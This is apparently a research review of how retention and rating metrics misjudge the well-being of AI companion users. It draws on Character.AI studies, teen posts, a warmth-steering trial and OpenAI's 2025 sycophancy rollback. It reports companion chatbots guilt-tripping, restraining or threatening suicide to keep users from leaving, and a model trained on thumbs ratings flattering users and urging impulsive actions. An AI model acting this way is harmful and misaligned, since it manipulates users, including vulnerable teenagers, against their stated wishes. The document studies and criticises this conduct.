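To correct for drop-out, the team used a Heckman correction, which estimates each person's chance of returning and adds a term based on that chance to the analysis. The method handles differences that the first survey recorded, such as age or intensity, but handles hidden ones only if its assumptions hold. Drop-out also makes it unsafe to compare simple averages across the two surveys. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 in the first and 4.41 in the second, but the second figure comes from a smaller and unhappier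 group, so it does not show that users' satisfaction fell by that much.

The researchers did not directly compare how the 108 people who stopped fared against those who stayed. Their main analysis counted those who stopped as having zero engagement, and the link between intensity and lower well-being was −0.08. When they excluded these people, it was −0.12. If leaving the app had brought a large improvement, including them should have made the link stronger. This faintly suggests that they did not do especially well, but it depends on how the researchers' scale treated a zero.

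It is also unclear whether these people had left only Character.AI or chatbots altogether, because the paper describes them both ways. Someone who moved to a rival app should not count as having stopped. Some may have left because the product changed. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) cites court papers in which the company's chief executive described adding advertisements in mid-2025, during the study, and replacing the company's own models with adapted versions of freely available ones to save money.

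### What retention can indicate

If an app starts with equal numbers of heavy and light users, one standard deviation above and below average use, then at the retention rates given above, heavy users would make up about 58% of those left after a year. This shift is noticeable but smaller than in the invented example earlier, where most of the distortion came from people who left in the first month. The Stanford-led surveys included nobody who had left that early, so they probably understate how much retention changes the mix of users.

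The follow-up suggests that retention is almost useless for judging whether users are better off. Heavy users were the most likely to stay, and they were doing no better than others with the same starting point, and perhaps slightly worse. That difference is too small, and its cause too uncertain, to treat high retention as a sign of harm. Surveys of this kind also cannot show whether a change that raises retention lowers well-being, which is what a company most needs to know.

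On the intensity scale at the second survey, participants leaned towards agreeing that they would be sorry if the characters were no longer available (4.46 out of 7), but towards disagreeing that they were proud to tell people they used them (2.84). A company that asked whether users would miss the app would therefore get a much more favourable answer than one that asked whether they would mention it to a friend. Embarrassment may explain part of the gap, since people can value something they would rather keep private.

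### What teenagers write about their own use

Both surveys covered only adults, although teenagers are a large part of the market. Zhang and colleagues cite a national survey in which about three-quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) studied what young users write on Reddit. They started with 895,600 posts from 260 forums, used software to find those probably written by 13- to 17-year-olds, and analysed excerpts from 3,930 of them. The posts concern several chatbots, including Character.AI, Replika and ChatGPT. The researchers paraphrased all quotations to protect the posters.

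Many posters recognized that they had lost control of their use. One kept choosing the chatbot over revision despite knowing that exams were close. Another used a companion almost every day at the expense of sleep, schoolwork and friends. A third did well in several hard classes but didn't enjoy it because they were thinking about the chatbot while the teacher spoke. One had a panic attack after waking to find the site down. These accounts fit the definition of dependence better than most of the evidence on Replika because the posters were neglecting things they wanted to do. In the company's figures, an evening spent with the chatbot instead of revising for an exam would count as a long session by a returning user.

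Payment can be a misleading sign of satisfaction in the same way. One poster kept renewing a paid plan because losing access felt unbearable, and another considered spending money they did not really have so that they could see how a new companion would develop.

Others said chatbots had helped them. One tried out different pronouns with a chatbot before using them with people, and came to understand their own gender better. Another practised romantic conversations and then told a crush how they felt. Several valued having someone to talk to when parents, friends and professionals were unavailable. The same person could have both kinds of experience, and either could lead to the same high rating.

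Like the Replika forum studies, this one cannot show how common such experiences are. About 44% of the posts touched on guilt, stigma, schoolwork, screen time or loss of control, but the search favoured posts that combined attachment with distress or overuse with attempts to quit. In a test, the software was right about 95% of the time when it labelled a post as a teenager's, but it missed about a quarter of the posts teenagers had written. People write about their overreliance only if they have noticed it, so teenagers who were equally dependent but saw no problem would be missing.

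### Lawsuits, limits on minors, bankruptcy and sale

The strongest pressure on Character.AI came from outside its own data, in lawsuits by several families who claimed that their teenage children had killed or harmed themselves after using the platform (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). The best-known case involves Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide in 2024. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, links Setzer's death to a breakdown closely tied to his romantic and sexual relationship with one of the characters. The company settled multiple lawsuits in early 2026, so those cases ended without a verdict on whether the app had caused the harm.

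In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters, and it introduced age checks. The posts that Namvarpour and colleagues studied expressed mixed reactions to age limits. Some posters supported blocking sexual content but objected to losing everything else. One could no longer use an app they had relied on to manage their mental health, and another left a platform that had asked to verify their face. Such departures lower retention, but they aren't evidence that the users were dissatisfied with the conversations.

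When Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, it told the court that it had "amassed a large and engaged user base", according to Bot Mutiny. Computing alone cost $13.8 million a month in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025, but income from all sources peaked at $5.3 million. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that, by the company's own account, the business would have been unsustainable even without its legal costs. The lawsuits therefore sped up a failure that would probably have happened without them.

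Character.AI named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC the winning bidder for its platform, with an offer of just over $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Harrison Dupré identifies the firm behind the bidder as Octave Advisors, a New York investment company. Investors had valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023. The bid comes to about $1.60 for each of some 20 million monthly users, a low price for an engaged audience. The sale still needed court approval, with a hearing set for December 7 and 8. The buyer plans to keep the app running and will receive adults' accounts, characters and chat histories, but not the accounts or data of users under 18. Attorneys general from 42 states had tried to block a sale over the privacy of children's chats, and said that 2.1 million of the 21 million American accounts belonged to minors.

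No public data show whether ratings or usage gave Character.AI any warning before users died. The company has not published the ratings, session lengths or return visits of the users in the lawsuits, or compared them with those of other users. A teenager in crisis who talks to a character for hours each night would resemble the most satisfied customers in usage data. The text of the chats would be more useful for spotting users at risk. In the chat histories that adults gave to Zhang and colleagues, software detected suicidal thoughts in almost a fifth of the most personal conversations.

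## Experiments on chatbots that resist a goodbye

The Character.AI surveys do not show whether a change that lengthens use also benefits users. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) ran experiments on one such change, in how the chatbot replies when the user says goodbye. Users who say goodbye have stated that they want to leave, so researchers can compare what they do next with that stated wish.

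### How often people say goodbye

Since people can close an app without a word, the team first checked how often they say goodbye by searching three sets of conversations for 60 expressions such as "gtg" and "ttyl". The team found a farewell in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, a chatbot that has been online since 2008. Farewells appeared in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a well-being app, and in 11.8% of 2,198 conversations from the week-long loneliness study described earlier.

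The share passed 50% in the longest conversations, which De Freitas and colleagues take as a sign that more involved users are more likely to say goodbye. Part of that rise may be due to the search method, which covered whole conversations and so had more chances to find a matching phrase in long ones. None of the three sets came from Replika, Character.AI or the other large companion apps, where users' habits may differ.

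### The audit of six apps

The team then sent goodbyes to chatbots on PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish, and collected 200 replies from each app. The users were simulated, although the abstract calls the 1,200 goodbyes "real farewells". OpenAI's GPT-4o exchanged four messages with the chatbot before the researchers sent a goodbye from a prepared list. Each conversation began with a new account or a fresh chat, so no relationship had built up. Two of the researchers read the replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six types.

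| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | The character mentions a new selfie and asks if the user wants to see it | 16% |
| Physical or coercive restraint | The character grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going." | 13% |
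| Ignoring the goodbye | The conversation continues as if the user had not sent it | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies combined tactics. Manipulative replies made up 59% of the total on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish produced none. The average for the first five apps is 37.4%, and including Flourish would lower it to 31%. The first version of the paper put the figure at 43%. The October 2025 version does not explain the change, and its closing discussion still calls the share "nearly half".

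Whether 37% is alarming depends on what counts as manipulation. A third of the manipulative replies were mild, such as "You're leaving already?", which a friend might well ask. Replies in which the chatbot tries to restrain the user are harder to excuse, but they made up only 5% of the five apps' replies. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the team picked popular characters at random, and some may have been written to be possessive.

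Flourish is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and unlike the others it sold no premium add-ons at the time. Its clean record shows that a companion app need not resist a goodbye, but it does not show that the business model explains the difference, because Flourish also has a different purpose and different users. Chai had the lowest rate of the five commercial apps even though it has trained models to lengthen conversations. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the replies come from training, developers' instructions or an unplanned side effect.

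### More messages without more enjoyment

The team ran two experiments to test whether such replies keep people talking, and a third to measure how people judge the replies and the app. The final samples total 3,458 American adults, although the abstract gives 3,300.

In the first experiment, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a chatbot the team had built on GPT-4. A pop-up then told them to choose one of three farewells and send it. Jessie replied to some people with an ordinary goodbye and to the others with one of five tactics from the audit (the team left out the tactic of ignoring the goodbye). Everyone could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

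After the ordinary goodbye, people stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. All five tactics increased how long people stayed and how many messages and words they wrote. The most effective was a fear-of-missing-out teaser, in which Jessie said there was "one more thing" to say before the user left. People who received it stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages on average.

The headline result of "up to 14×" refers to this increase in messages. The ratio is large partly because hardly anyone wrote anything after an ordinary goodbye. In absolute terms, the teaser added about three messages and 82 seconds.

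Afterwards, participants rated how they had felt when they read Jessie's reply. The team used these ratings in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate factor. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words for all five tactics, but not the extra time, which is consistent with participants sending short bursts of complaint. Curiosity helped explain all three increases for the teaser. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of them.

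Two of the authors also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In 75%, the participant said again that they wanted to leave, and in 43% they replied politely, often to soften their exit. One person answered a plea with "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". Another, whose arm Jessie had grabbed, offered to talk again after eight that evening. Both replies would count as engagement in a company's usage figures.

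The second experiment gives better evidence about enjoyment. The team randomly assigned 1,160 people to chat for either 5 or 15 minutes and then receive either the teaser or an ordinary goodbye. People again sent far more messages after the teaser. On a 100-point scale, those who had chatted for 15 minutes expected about as much enjoyment from continuing after the teaser (56.8) as after the ordinary goodbye (57.7), but the teaser left them much more curious (67.7 against 52.5). The five-minute group showed the same pattern.

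Because the teaser was randomly assigned, this comparison shows that a product change can increase time spent without changing expected enjoyment. This resembles the gap between wanting and liking. A company that ran the same comparison as an A/B test and looked only at session length would conclude that the teaser was better. Selection, weighting and judgement effects cannot explain the result, since time spent rose among people who had met Jessie minutes earlier.

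The claim that curiosity and anger "drove" the effect is less well supported. The team randomly assigned the chatbot's replies but not people's feelings, so people who felt curious may have differed in other ways from people who did not. Curiosity also explains little of the increase. In the second experiment, it accounted for six or seven extra seconds and about 0.3 of a message. If the teaser's total effect was about the same as in the first experiment, curiosity accounted for less than a tenth of it. Much of the rest may be ordinary manners, because someone who is told there is one more thing has to answer to hear it.

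The enjoyment questions were also narrow, asking whether continuing would be fun or pleasant but not whether people were satisfied with the conversation or the app. The teaser did not reduce expected enjoyment, so a company could fairly reply that it took a minute and a half of people's time and did them no measurable harm.

Manipulative replies to goodbyes may have little effect on an app's overall figures. If 12% of conversations include a goodbye, 37% of those goodbyes get a manipulative reply, and each such reply adds 40 seconds (roughly the average in the first experiment), the average conversation would be about two seconds longer. Such replies therefore cannot explain much of the 75 minutes a day that people spent on Character.AI, unless live apps repeat them many times or the replies work far better on attached users.

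### Whether people notice

In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a two-line exchange on an invented app called Companiona. A user said they were leaving, and the app's reply either was neutral or used one of the five tactics. Participants rated how manipulative the reply seemed, how likely they would be to stop using the app and how likely they would be to criticise it to others. The table shows their answers alongside the results of the first experiment.

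| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards (first experiment) | Intent to quit, 0–100 (last experiment) | Intent to criticise, 0–100 (last experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary or neutral | 0.23 | 45.6 | 35.5 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 70.0 | 62.1 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 47.9 | 39.2 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 60.2 | 52.0 |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 73.8 | 67.3 |
| Teaser (fear of missing out) | 3.60 | 43.0 | 35.6 |

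Participants rated all five tactics as more manipulative than the neutral reply. Some people in the first experiment had noticed the manipulation without being asked about it. One posted a screenshot on Reddit, where other participants called the chatbot "clingy", "whiny" and "possessive". People can therefore recognise these tactics, at least when they have no bond with the chatbot. Harvard VPAL's later summary of the research, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), adds that people who perceive manipulative intent are less likely to keep chatting out of curiosity.

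Restraint, emotional neglect and pressure to respond raised participants' intent to quit the app and to criticise it. Neither premature exit nor the teaser, the tactic that kept people longest, raised either intent by a statistically significant amount. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that such tactics work without people detecting them, but their participants rated the teaser as manipulative, and so seem to have noticed it without minding much.

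Comparing the teaser with the neutral reply may understate the backlash. The neutral reply, "Okay. That's all for now", is curt for a companion, and the people who saw it already scored 45.6 on intent to quit. The teaser might have looked worse against a warmer goodbye.

In the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas advised companies to think seriously about whether to keep using these tactics, or at least to consider "maybe only using some of them rather than others". A company that chose which tactics to keep by looking only at the table would keep the teaser, because complaints and cancellations would give it little reason to stop, even though users had said they wanted to leave.

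All three experiments used recruited adults who had no history with the chatbot. In the first two, a timer ended the conversation, so many participants may not have wanted to leave then. In the third, participants only read an exchange and predicted what they would do. Nobody measured whether participants would have opened the app again the next day.

The chat's length made no difference in the second experiment, but 15 minutes is not long enough to form a bond. An attached user might feel the guilt that participants who had just met Jessie did not, and stay much longer. Or the user might close the app anyway, having heard the same plea many times.

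### Users with a bond who tried to leave

In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun a romantic relationship with a chatbot between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen also shared excerpts from their chats. Participants used companion apps such as Replika, Character.AI and Kindroid, and general chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek.

In the most serious case, a woman's Character.AI companion insulted her and told her to change her dress before a party. When she tried to break up with it, it said it would kill itself if she left. She ended the relationship, but the threat frightened her so much that she is afraid to try another.

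Another woman decided to delete Replika after an exam because she no longer needed the support. Her farewell conversation with it made her "second-guess everything", and she wondered whether to keep the app. In retention figures, a month of such hesitation would look the same as a month of contented use. A Kindroid user who had resolved to leave went back without any plea, because he liked that the characters could wave and move their mouths as they spoke.

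When another participant argued with her companion on the app BIMOBIMO, the character would angrily block her, and she had to win him back. The arguments quickly used up her free daily messages, and then she had to pay for more. The company's figures would have shown more messages and a sale on the days when the relationship was at its worst.

Chen and Hiniker conclude that companies design companions to hold on to users. Their interviews are better evidence that companions hold on to users than that companies designed them to, because users cannot see why a model produced a reply. Another user created the character that threatened suicide, basing it on a character in a book who had a mental illness. Character.AI was responsible for letting the threat through, but that does not mean the company intended it as a way to retain users.

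Six of the 16 relationships had ended by the time of the study, and the companions did not always discourage users from having a life outside the relationship. When the Replika user said she would like to go out and talk to people, her companion agreed that she should, but added that she would always have it to come back to. Another participant said his companion helped his mental health enough to justify the $40 he paid.

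The study had 16 participants, recruited through Reddit, RedNote and Discord and chosen partly because they had posted about their relationships, so it cannot show how common these experiences are. Unlike the experiments, it includes accounts from people with months of shared history of what happened when they pulled away. Many of them recognised the behaviour as unreasonable, and some stayed anyway. Whether attachment generally makes such judgements worse is discussed later.

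A company certainly designed one message about leaving, because it was part of the app's own menus. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) quotes the warning that Character.AI displayed in 2025 to users who started to delete their accounts. It listed what they would lose, including characters, chats and posts, but also "the love that we shared" and "the memories we have together". Any app should warn people before it erases their data, but a plain list would have done that, and the phrases about love and memories only add a reason to feel guilty.

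One Reddit user called the message manipulative and feared it would make children change their minds about leaving at the last moment. Neither Character.AI nor outside researchers have published a test of whether the message changes users' minds. If it does, some of the accounts that stay open belong to people who had already decided to leave.

Deleting an app does not always end its use, either. Shen and colleagues studied 334 Reddit posts and comments by people who described their own chatbot use as addictive. In 28 of them, the user rated an attempt to cut down or stop, calling it helpful in 13 cases but not in the other 15. One person repeatedly deleted the app and downloaded it again. Depending on how a company counts, each reinstallation could appear in its figures as a new download or a returning user.

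## A four-week trial in which liking fell and attachment grew

Participants in the goodbye experiments had known the chatbot for 15 minutes at most. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, gave people time to build up a history with one. The team, from Oxford University and the UK government's AI Security Institute, randomly assigned British adults to warmer or colder versions of the same chatbot and followed them for four weeks. (OpenAI and MIT's four-week trial of ChatGPT, covered in the next section, is a separate study.)

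Of the 2,028 adults who signed up, 1,996 had at least one session and 1,820 reached the end. They talked to the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes each weekday, up to 20 times in all. In a parallel study, 1,506 people from the same pool had a single session, and 1,303 of them answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

All participants came from Prolific, like those in the Character.AI surveys. Hardly anyone dropped out, and each person rated each session once, so selection and weighting effects can explain little of the results below.

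### How the researchers set the chatbot's warmth

The chatbot ran on Llama-3.1-70B, which anyone can download and modify. A language model turns text into lists of numbers, called activations, and updates them layer by layer before it produces each word. The researchers looked for a pattern in these numbers that separates sociable replies from businesslike ones.

They started with about 16,000 examples, each consisting of a prompt and two possible replies. In one reply the chatbot tried to build a relationship by joking, claiming feelings or experiences of its own, or showing an interest in the user. In the other it kept its distance. A training procedure then found a single list of numbers, the steering vector *v*, that made the first kind of reply more likely when added to the activations and the second kind more likely when subtracted. During the trial, the team changed the activations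 at one layer by the rule

new activations = old activations + λ × *v*

where λ is the dose. Participants received one of five doses: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. Most of the comparisons below are between the two positive doses (the warm models) and the two negative ones (the cold models).

The trial used steering to control the model's warmth because users can talk a model out of written instructions to be friendly. In simulated conversations, a request to be less friendly lowered the warmth of instructed models by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the warmth of strongly steered models changed by less than a quarter of a point. A preliminary study with 297 people confirmed that they noticed the differences in warmth and still found the replies coherent.

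However, the vector changed sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, as well as warmth. Scores on a sycophancy test rose from 36.9% at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5, a somewhat wider range of doses than the trial used. Some of the effects may therefore be due to flattery, and the trial cannot separate these from the effects of warmth.

The team also randomly assigned each person to discuss emotional and personal matters or debate UK policy, and randomly varied whether the chatbot remembered earlier sessions. Participants clearly noticed the memory, but it made no difference to their ratings.

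### Ratings over 20 sessions

After each session, participants rated how likeable, engaging and helpful the chatbot was. Each Friday they answered questions about their bond with it. The table shows how many points higher the warm models scored than the cold ones on 100-point scales. The figures are averages over the month, except for the last row, which comes from the final survey.

| Measure | Lead of warm models over cold (points) |
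|---|---|
| Likeability | 7.4 |
| Engagingness | 5.4 |
| Helpfulness | 0.2 (not statistically significant) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 |
| Feeling connected and understood | 10.3 |
| Reliance on the chatbot | 2.7 |
| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | 2.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | 5.8 |

The average engagingness rating hides a large change over the month. The warm models led by 11 points after the first session but by only 4 after the twentieth. Their ratings fell by 0.17 points per session, or about three points over the month, while ratings of the cold models rose by slightly more. If participants had merely tired of filling in surveys, we would expect both sets of ratings to fall.

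The warm models, however, had no clear lead in helpfulness over the month, and the difference between them and the other models did not change significantly with time. Participants could evidently enjoy a chatbot's company without finding it more useful.

People preferred a chatbot with a warmth dose of 0.5 to one with a dose of 1, whose displays of emotion and claims of experience seem to have put some of them off. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and the median 2025 model matched a dose of about 0.27. Ordinary chatbots were therefore already moderately warm, so most of the trial's comparisons are with a chatbot colder than people were used to.

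Emotional conversations also lost their early appeal. They were at first 2.7 points more engaging than political ones, but had no clear advantage over the month as a whole. The warm models improved participants' mood by about three points more than the cold ones did, but this benefit shrank over the weeks.

### Sadness, goodbyes and future plans

The main measure of attachment was separation distress. Participants rated their agreement with "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Their ratings rose by about two points a week on average across all versions of the chatbot. They rose faster with warmer versions, and the gap between the coldest and warmest widened by about 1.2 points a week.

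Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good. A bond should show at that point, but the timing makes the result look less like a steadily growing craving. Some people may also have been sorry that the study was ending, since they were paid and 93% said they had enjoyed it. Neither explanation accounts for the six-point difference between warm and cold models, because everyone faced the same ending.

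The feeling of being connected and understood, another part of the bond, fell by 1.7 points a week, and faster with warmer models. In a long friendship or marriage, understanding may deepen as excitement fades, but Kirk and colleagues point out that it did not deepen here.

Separation distress is also only one of the four parts of attachment in Bowlby's theory. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a critical review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots, which found that none of the evidence amounted to full attachment. Kirk and colleagues asked whether people wished they could discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions, which comes close to turning to it for comfort, but did not ask whether it gave them the confidence to explore. Their results support the claim that people formed an emotional bond, though a mild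 one for most. Average scores on every attachment measure except comfort with sharing personal thoughts were below the midpoint of the scale.

At the end of the trial, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye to the chatbot and finishing at once. Saying goodbye took extra time and earned no extra pay. About 44% chose to say goodbye, and they reported far more separation distress than the rest (65.6 against 35.9). In the single-session study, 28% chose to say goodbye.

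The goodbye figure includes people who had spent a month debating policy with a cold chatbot, and the difference between the warm and cold groups was not statistically significant, so the figure is not good evidence of an effect of warmth. Many people said goodbye to the coldest model, perhaps out of curiosity about how it would respond, and 15.8% of them felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other doses. The extra sessions may not explain the gap between 44% and 28% either, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to one study or the other. People willing to sign up for a month of daily conversations may already be more inclined to say goodbye to a chatbot.

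The evidence for an effect on future plans is stronger. After adjustment for their initial answers, participants who had talked to a warm model rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship later. Emotional conversations raised this intention by 7.4 points. In the single-session study, neither warmth nor topic had a clear effect a month later. Warm models also shifted people's view of the chatbot 14.5 points from "tool" toward "friend", although the average participant still saw it as a tool. After a month with a warm model, people were 11 points more inclined to say that AI systems in general seem conscious and 5 points more inclined to believe that they are.

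### No measurable gain in health

Before and after the month, participants completed standard questionnaires on depression and anxiety, general well-being, loneliness and social contact. The researchers combined the answers into one score for emotional health and one for social health. Warm models changed the emotional score by −0.02 standard deviations and the social score by 0.05, and neither change differs reliably from zero. The margins of error are narrow enough to make a large benefit unlikely, with upper limits of 0.06 and 0.13, and a large harm is equally unlikely.

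Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so this comparison tests whether a warm chatbot is better for people than a cold one, not whether having a chatbot is better than having none. To address the second question, Kirk and colleagues compared the month-long participants with people who had a single session. People who discussed politics every day ended the month with slightly better emotional health (by 0.16 standard deviations), but people who discussed their feelings and problems ended it no better. The researchers adjusted for health at the start, but people who volunteer for 20 sessions could still differ from people who volunteer for one in ways that affect their health over the month.

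The trial assigned conversation topics at random, and emotional conversations left people 0.09 standard deviations worse off than political ones. The difference was small and only just statistically significant (p = 0.037). Kirk and colleagues interpret it as a missed benefit, because the emotional conversations did not seem to leave anyone worse off than a single session did.

Other trials have found benefits. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a six-week study in which college students given a wellness companion improved in emotional and general well-being compared with students without one. It also cites a study in which daily texting with an AI companion relieved loneliness less than daily texting with a randomly assigned student, although the human pairs had also met briefly in person. These findings are compatible with the British trial, because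 an app built to improve well-being may do more for people than no app, even if making a general chatbot friendlier adds nothing.

### People who liked the chatbot less and missed it more

Average liking can fall while average wanting rises even if no single person changes in both ways, so the researchers also estimated both trends for each participant. "Liking" combined the daily ratings of likeability and engagingness, and "wanting" was the weekly rating of separation distress. The researchers then sorted participants into four groups by whether each trend went up or down.

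| Profile | Liking | Wanting | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned engagement | Rose | Rose | 44.8% |
| Aligned disengagement | Fell | Fell | 19.1% |
| Satiation | Rose | Fell | 12.7% |
| "Decoupled dependency" | Fell | Rose | 23.4% |

In the talk *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen, of the AI Security Institute team, summarised the trial too broadly by saying that people sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less. Liking rose for 57.5% of participants, and the trial measured whether people intended to seek companionship, not whether they later did.

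The 23.4% figure is also weaker evidence than it looks. Liking fell for 42.5% of participants and wanting rose for 68.2%. If the two trends were independent, 0.425 × 0.682, or 29%, would have shown both by chance. The actual share was lower because liking and wanting tended to move together. Each person's wanting trend was also based on only four weekly answers, and the statistical method pulls uncertain individual trends towards the group average. Since average distress rose, largely in the last week, someone with no clear trend would probably have counted as wanting the chatbot more.

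Comparing the randomly assigned groups is more informative, because this kind of noise should affect warm and cold models about equally. The researchers expressed the difference as a "number needed to harm", a measure from epidemiology:

number needed to harm = 1 / (share affected among the exposed − share affected among the unexposed)

The result was 20 for warm models compared with cold ones, meaning that for every 20 people, one more ended up in the last group with a warm model than with a cold one. That is a difference of five percentage points, and the published figures imply shares of roughly 26% for warm models and 21% for cold ones. The result was 28 for emotional topics compared with political ones. For people who had both a warm model and emotional topics, compared with people who had neither, it was 12, a difference of about eight points.

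Warmth increased the number of people in this group, but partly because liking fell on average with warm models and rose with cold ones. More users of warm models would therefore have a downward liking trend even if warmth had no effect on wanting. Another test used the size of each person's trends as well as their direction, and found a moderate difference of 0.44 to 0.65 standard deviations in the companionship conditions. This test also combines a fall in liking with a rise in wanting, so it has the same limitation.

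The words "dependency" and "harm" overstate what the trial measured, because the researchers didn't ask participants about trouble functioning or failed attempts to cut down. Sadness at the end of the week is also an imperfect measure of wanting. Because the researchers paid participants to attend and fixed the schedule, the trial cannot show whether those who missed the chatbot most would have opened it more often on their own.

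The participants were also very different from typical companion-app users. The researchers chose them to resemble the British adult population, and only about 5% had used an AI product made for companionship. Their ten minutes a day was far less than Character.AI users averaged. A group with more isolated or distressed people might show larger or different effects.

Participants with worse social health at the start of the trial found the chatbot less engaging than others did, but said they were more likely to seek AI companionship in future. Those who already used AI heavily reported 11 points more separation distress than those who rarely or never used it, and nearly 20 points more interest in future AI companionship. These differences appeared with every kind of chatbot. In 104 tests, the researchers found no group that reacted more strongly than others to the combination of a warm model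 and emotional topics.

### First-session ratings

Companies commonly train chatbots on preferences that people express within a single conversation. In this trial, first-session ratings exaggerated the appeal of warmth, since nearly two-thirds of the warm models' lead in engagingness had disappeared by the twentieth session. The warm models were still ahead, however, so the ranking had not changed. If the trends had continued linearly, the remaining lead would have disappeared after about 11 more sessions, but novelty may wear off quickly and then level out.

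Exaggeration still matters when a company has to trade one quality against another. Suppose a warmer style lowers some other quality, which the company values equally, by six points. The warm style would come out five points ahead on first-session ratings but two points behind on ratings from the twentieth session. A company that relied on the first session would ship a style that its users would mark down within a month.

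The later ratings came from the same people answering the same questions, so they can be compared with the earlier ones. Participants still seemed able to judge the warm chatbot, at least in part. As they became sadder about losing it, they reported that it was less engaging and understood them less well. If attachment had strongly inflated their ratings, these scores should have held steady or risen. Attachment may still have slowed the fall, but the trial cannot show what the ratings would have been without it.

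This decline would be harder to detect in a live app than it was in the trial. The company would need to keep surveying the same users, including those losing interest, and compare each person's later ratings with their earlier ones. It would also have to keep users long enough to find out that they could come to like a plainer chatbot. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that unpaid users might leave before then.

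Over the month, participants rated emotional conversations about two points higher than political ones for likeability but four points lower for helpfulness, and the emotional conversations left them in slightly worse emotional health. In that comparison, helpfulness ratings were a better guide to how people were doing than likeability ratings. "Helpful" may have meant something different to someone debating NHS reform than to someone talking about a divorce, so the finding needs a test in which everyone discusses the same topics.

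## ChatGPT: thumbs data, the GPT-4o rollback and users who wanted the model back

OpenAI does not sell ChatGPT as a companion, but the Elon University survey showed that far more people use it than Character.AI for social, emotional or personal purposes. OpenAI has also published an account of an update in which users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings helped make the model worse.

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company cares less about time spent than about whether people got what they came for. The company also tracks whether they return each day, week or month, "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". The Character.AI surveys gave little support for this usual reading of retention.

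### The April 2025 update

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in early 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updated it. During training, several reward signals score each reply on such things as whether it is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Engineers decide how much each signal counts.

The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on thumbs data. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

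Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the total reward is

total = (1 − w) × main score + w × thumbs score

where *w* is the weight on thumbs data. A frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.6 on thumbs, and a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. When *w* is 0.3, the frank reply wins by 0.74 to 0.69. When *w* is 0.5, the flattering one wins by 0.75 to 0.70. The switch comes at 0.4, so a modest change in the weight can reverse which reply the training favours, even though no user has changed their mind about either.

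The update then went through OpenAI's usual checks. Automated tests generally looked good, and users seemed to like the new model in a small A/B test that compared thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that users of the winning version, known internally as HH, were also more likely to come back daily.

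Staff who tried the model by hand had doubts about it. OpenAI says some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and validate the user, and employees set up a Slack channel to discuss it. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy to check these doubts, and it released the update based on users' response.

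The A/B test was a weaker check than it appeared because it counted thumbs-up among its measures of success, and training had already rewarded the model for replies likely to get a thumbs-up. A model that had learned to get approval through flattery would probably pass.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost at once. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI later said the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

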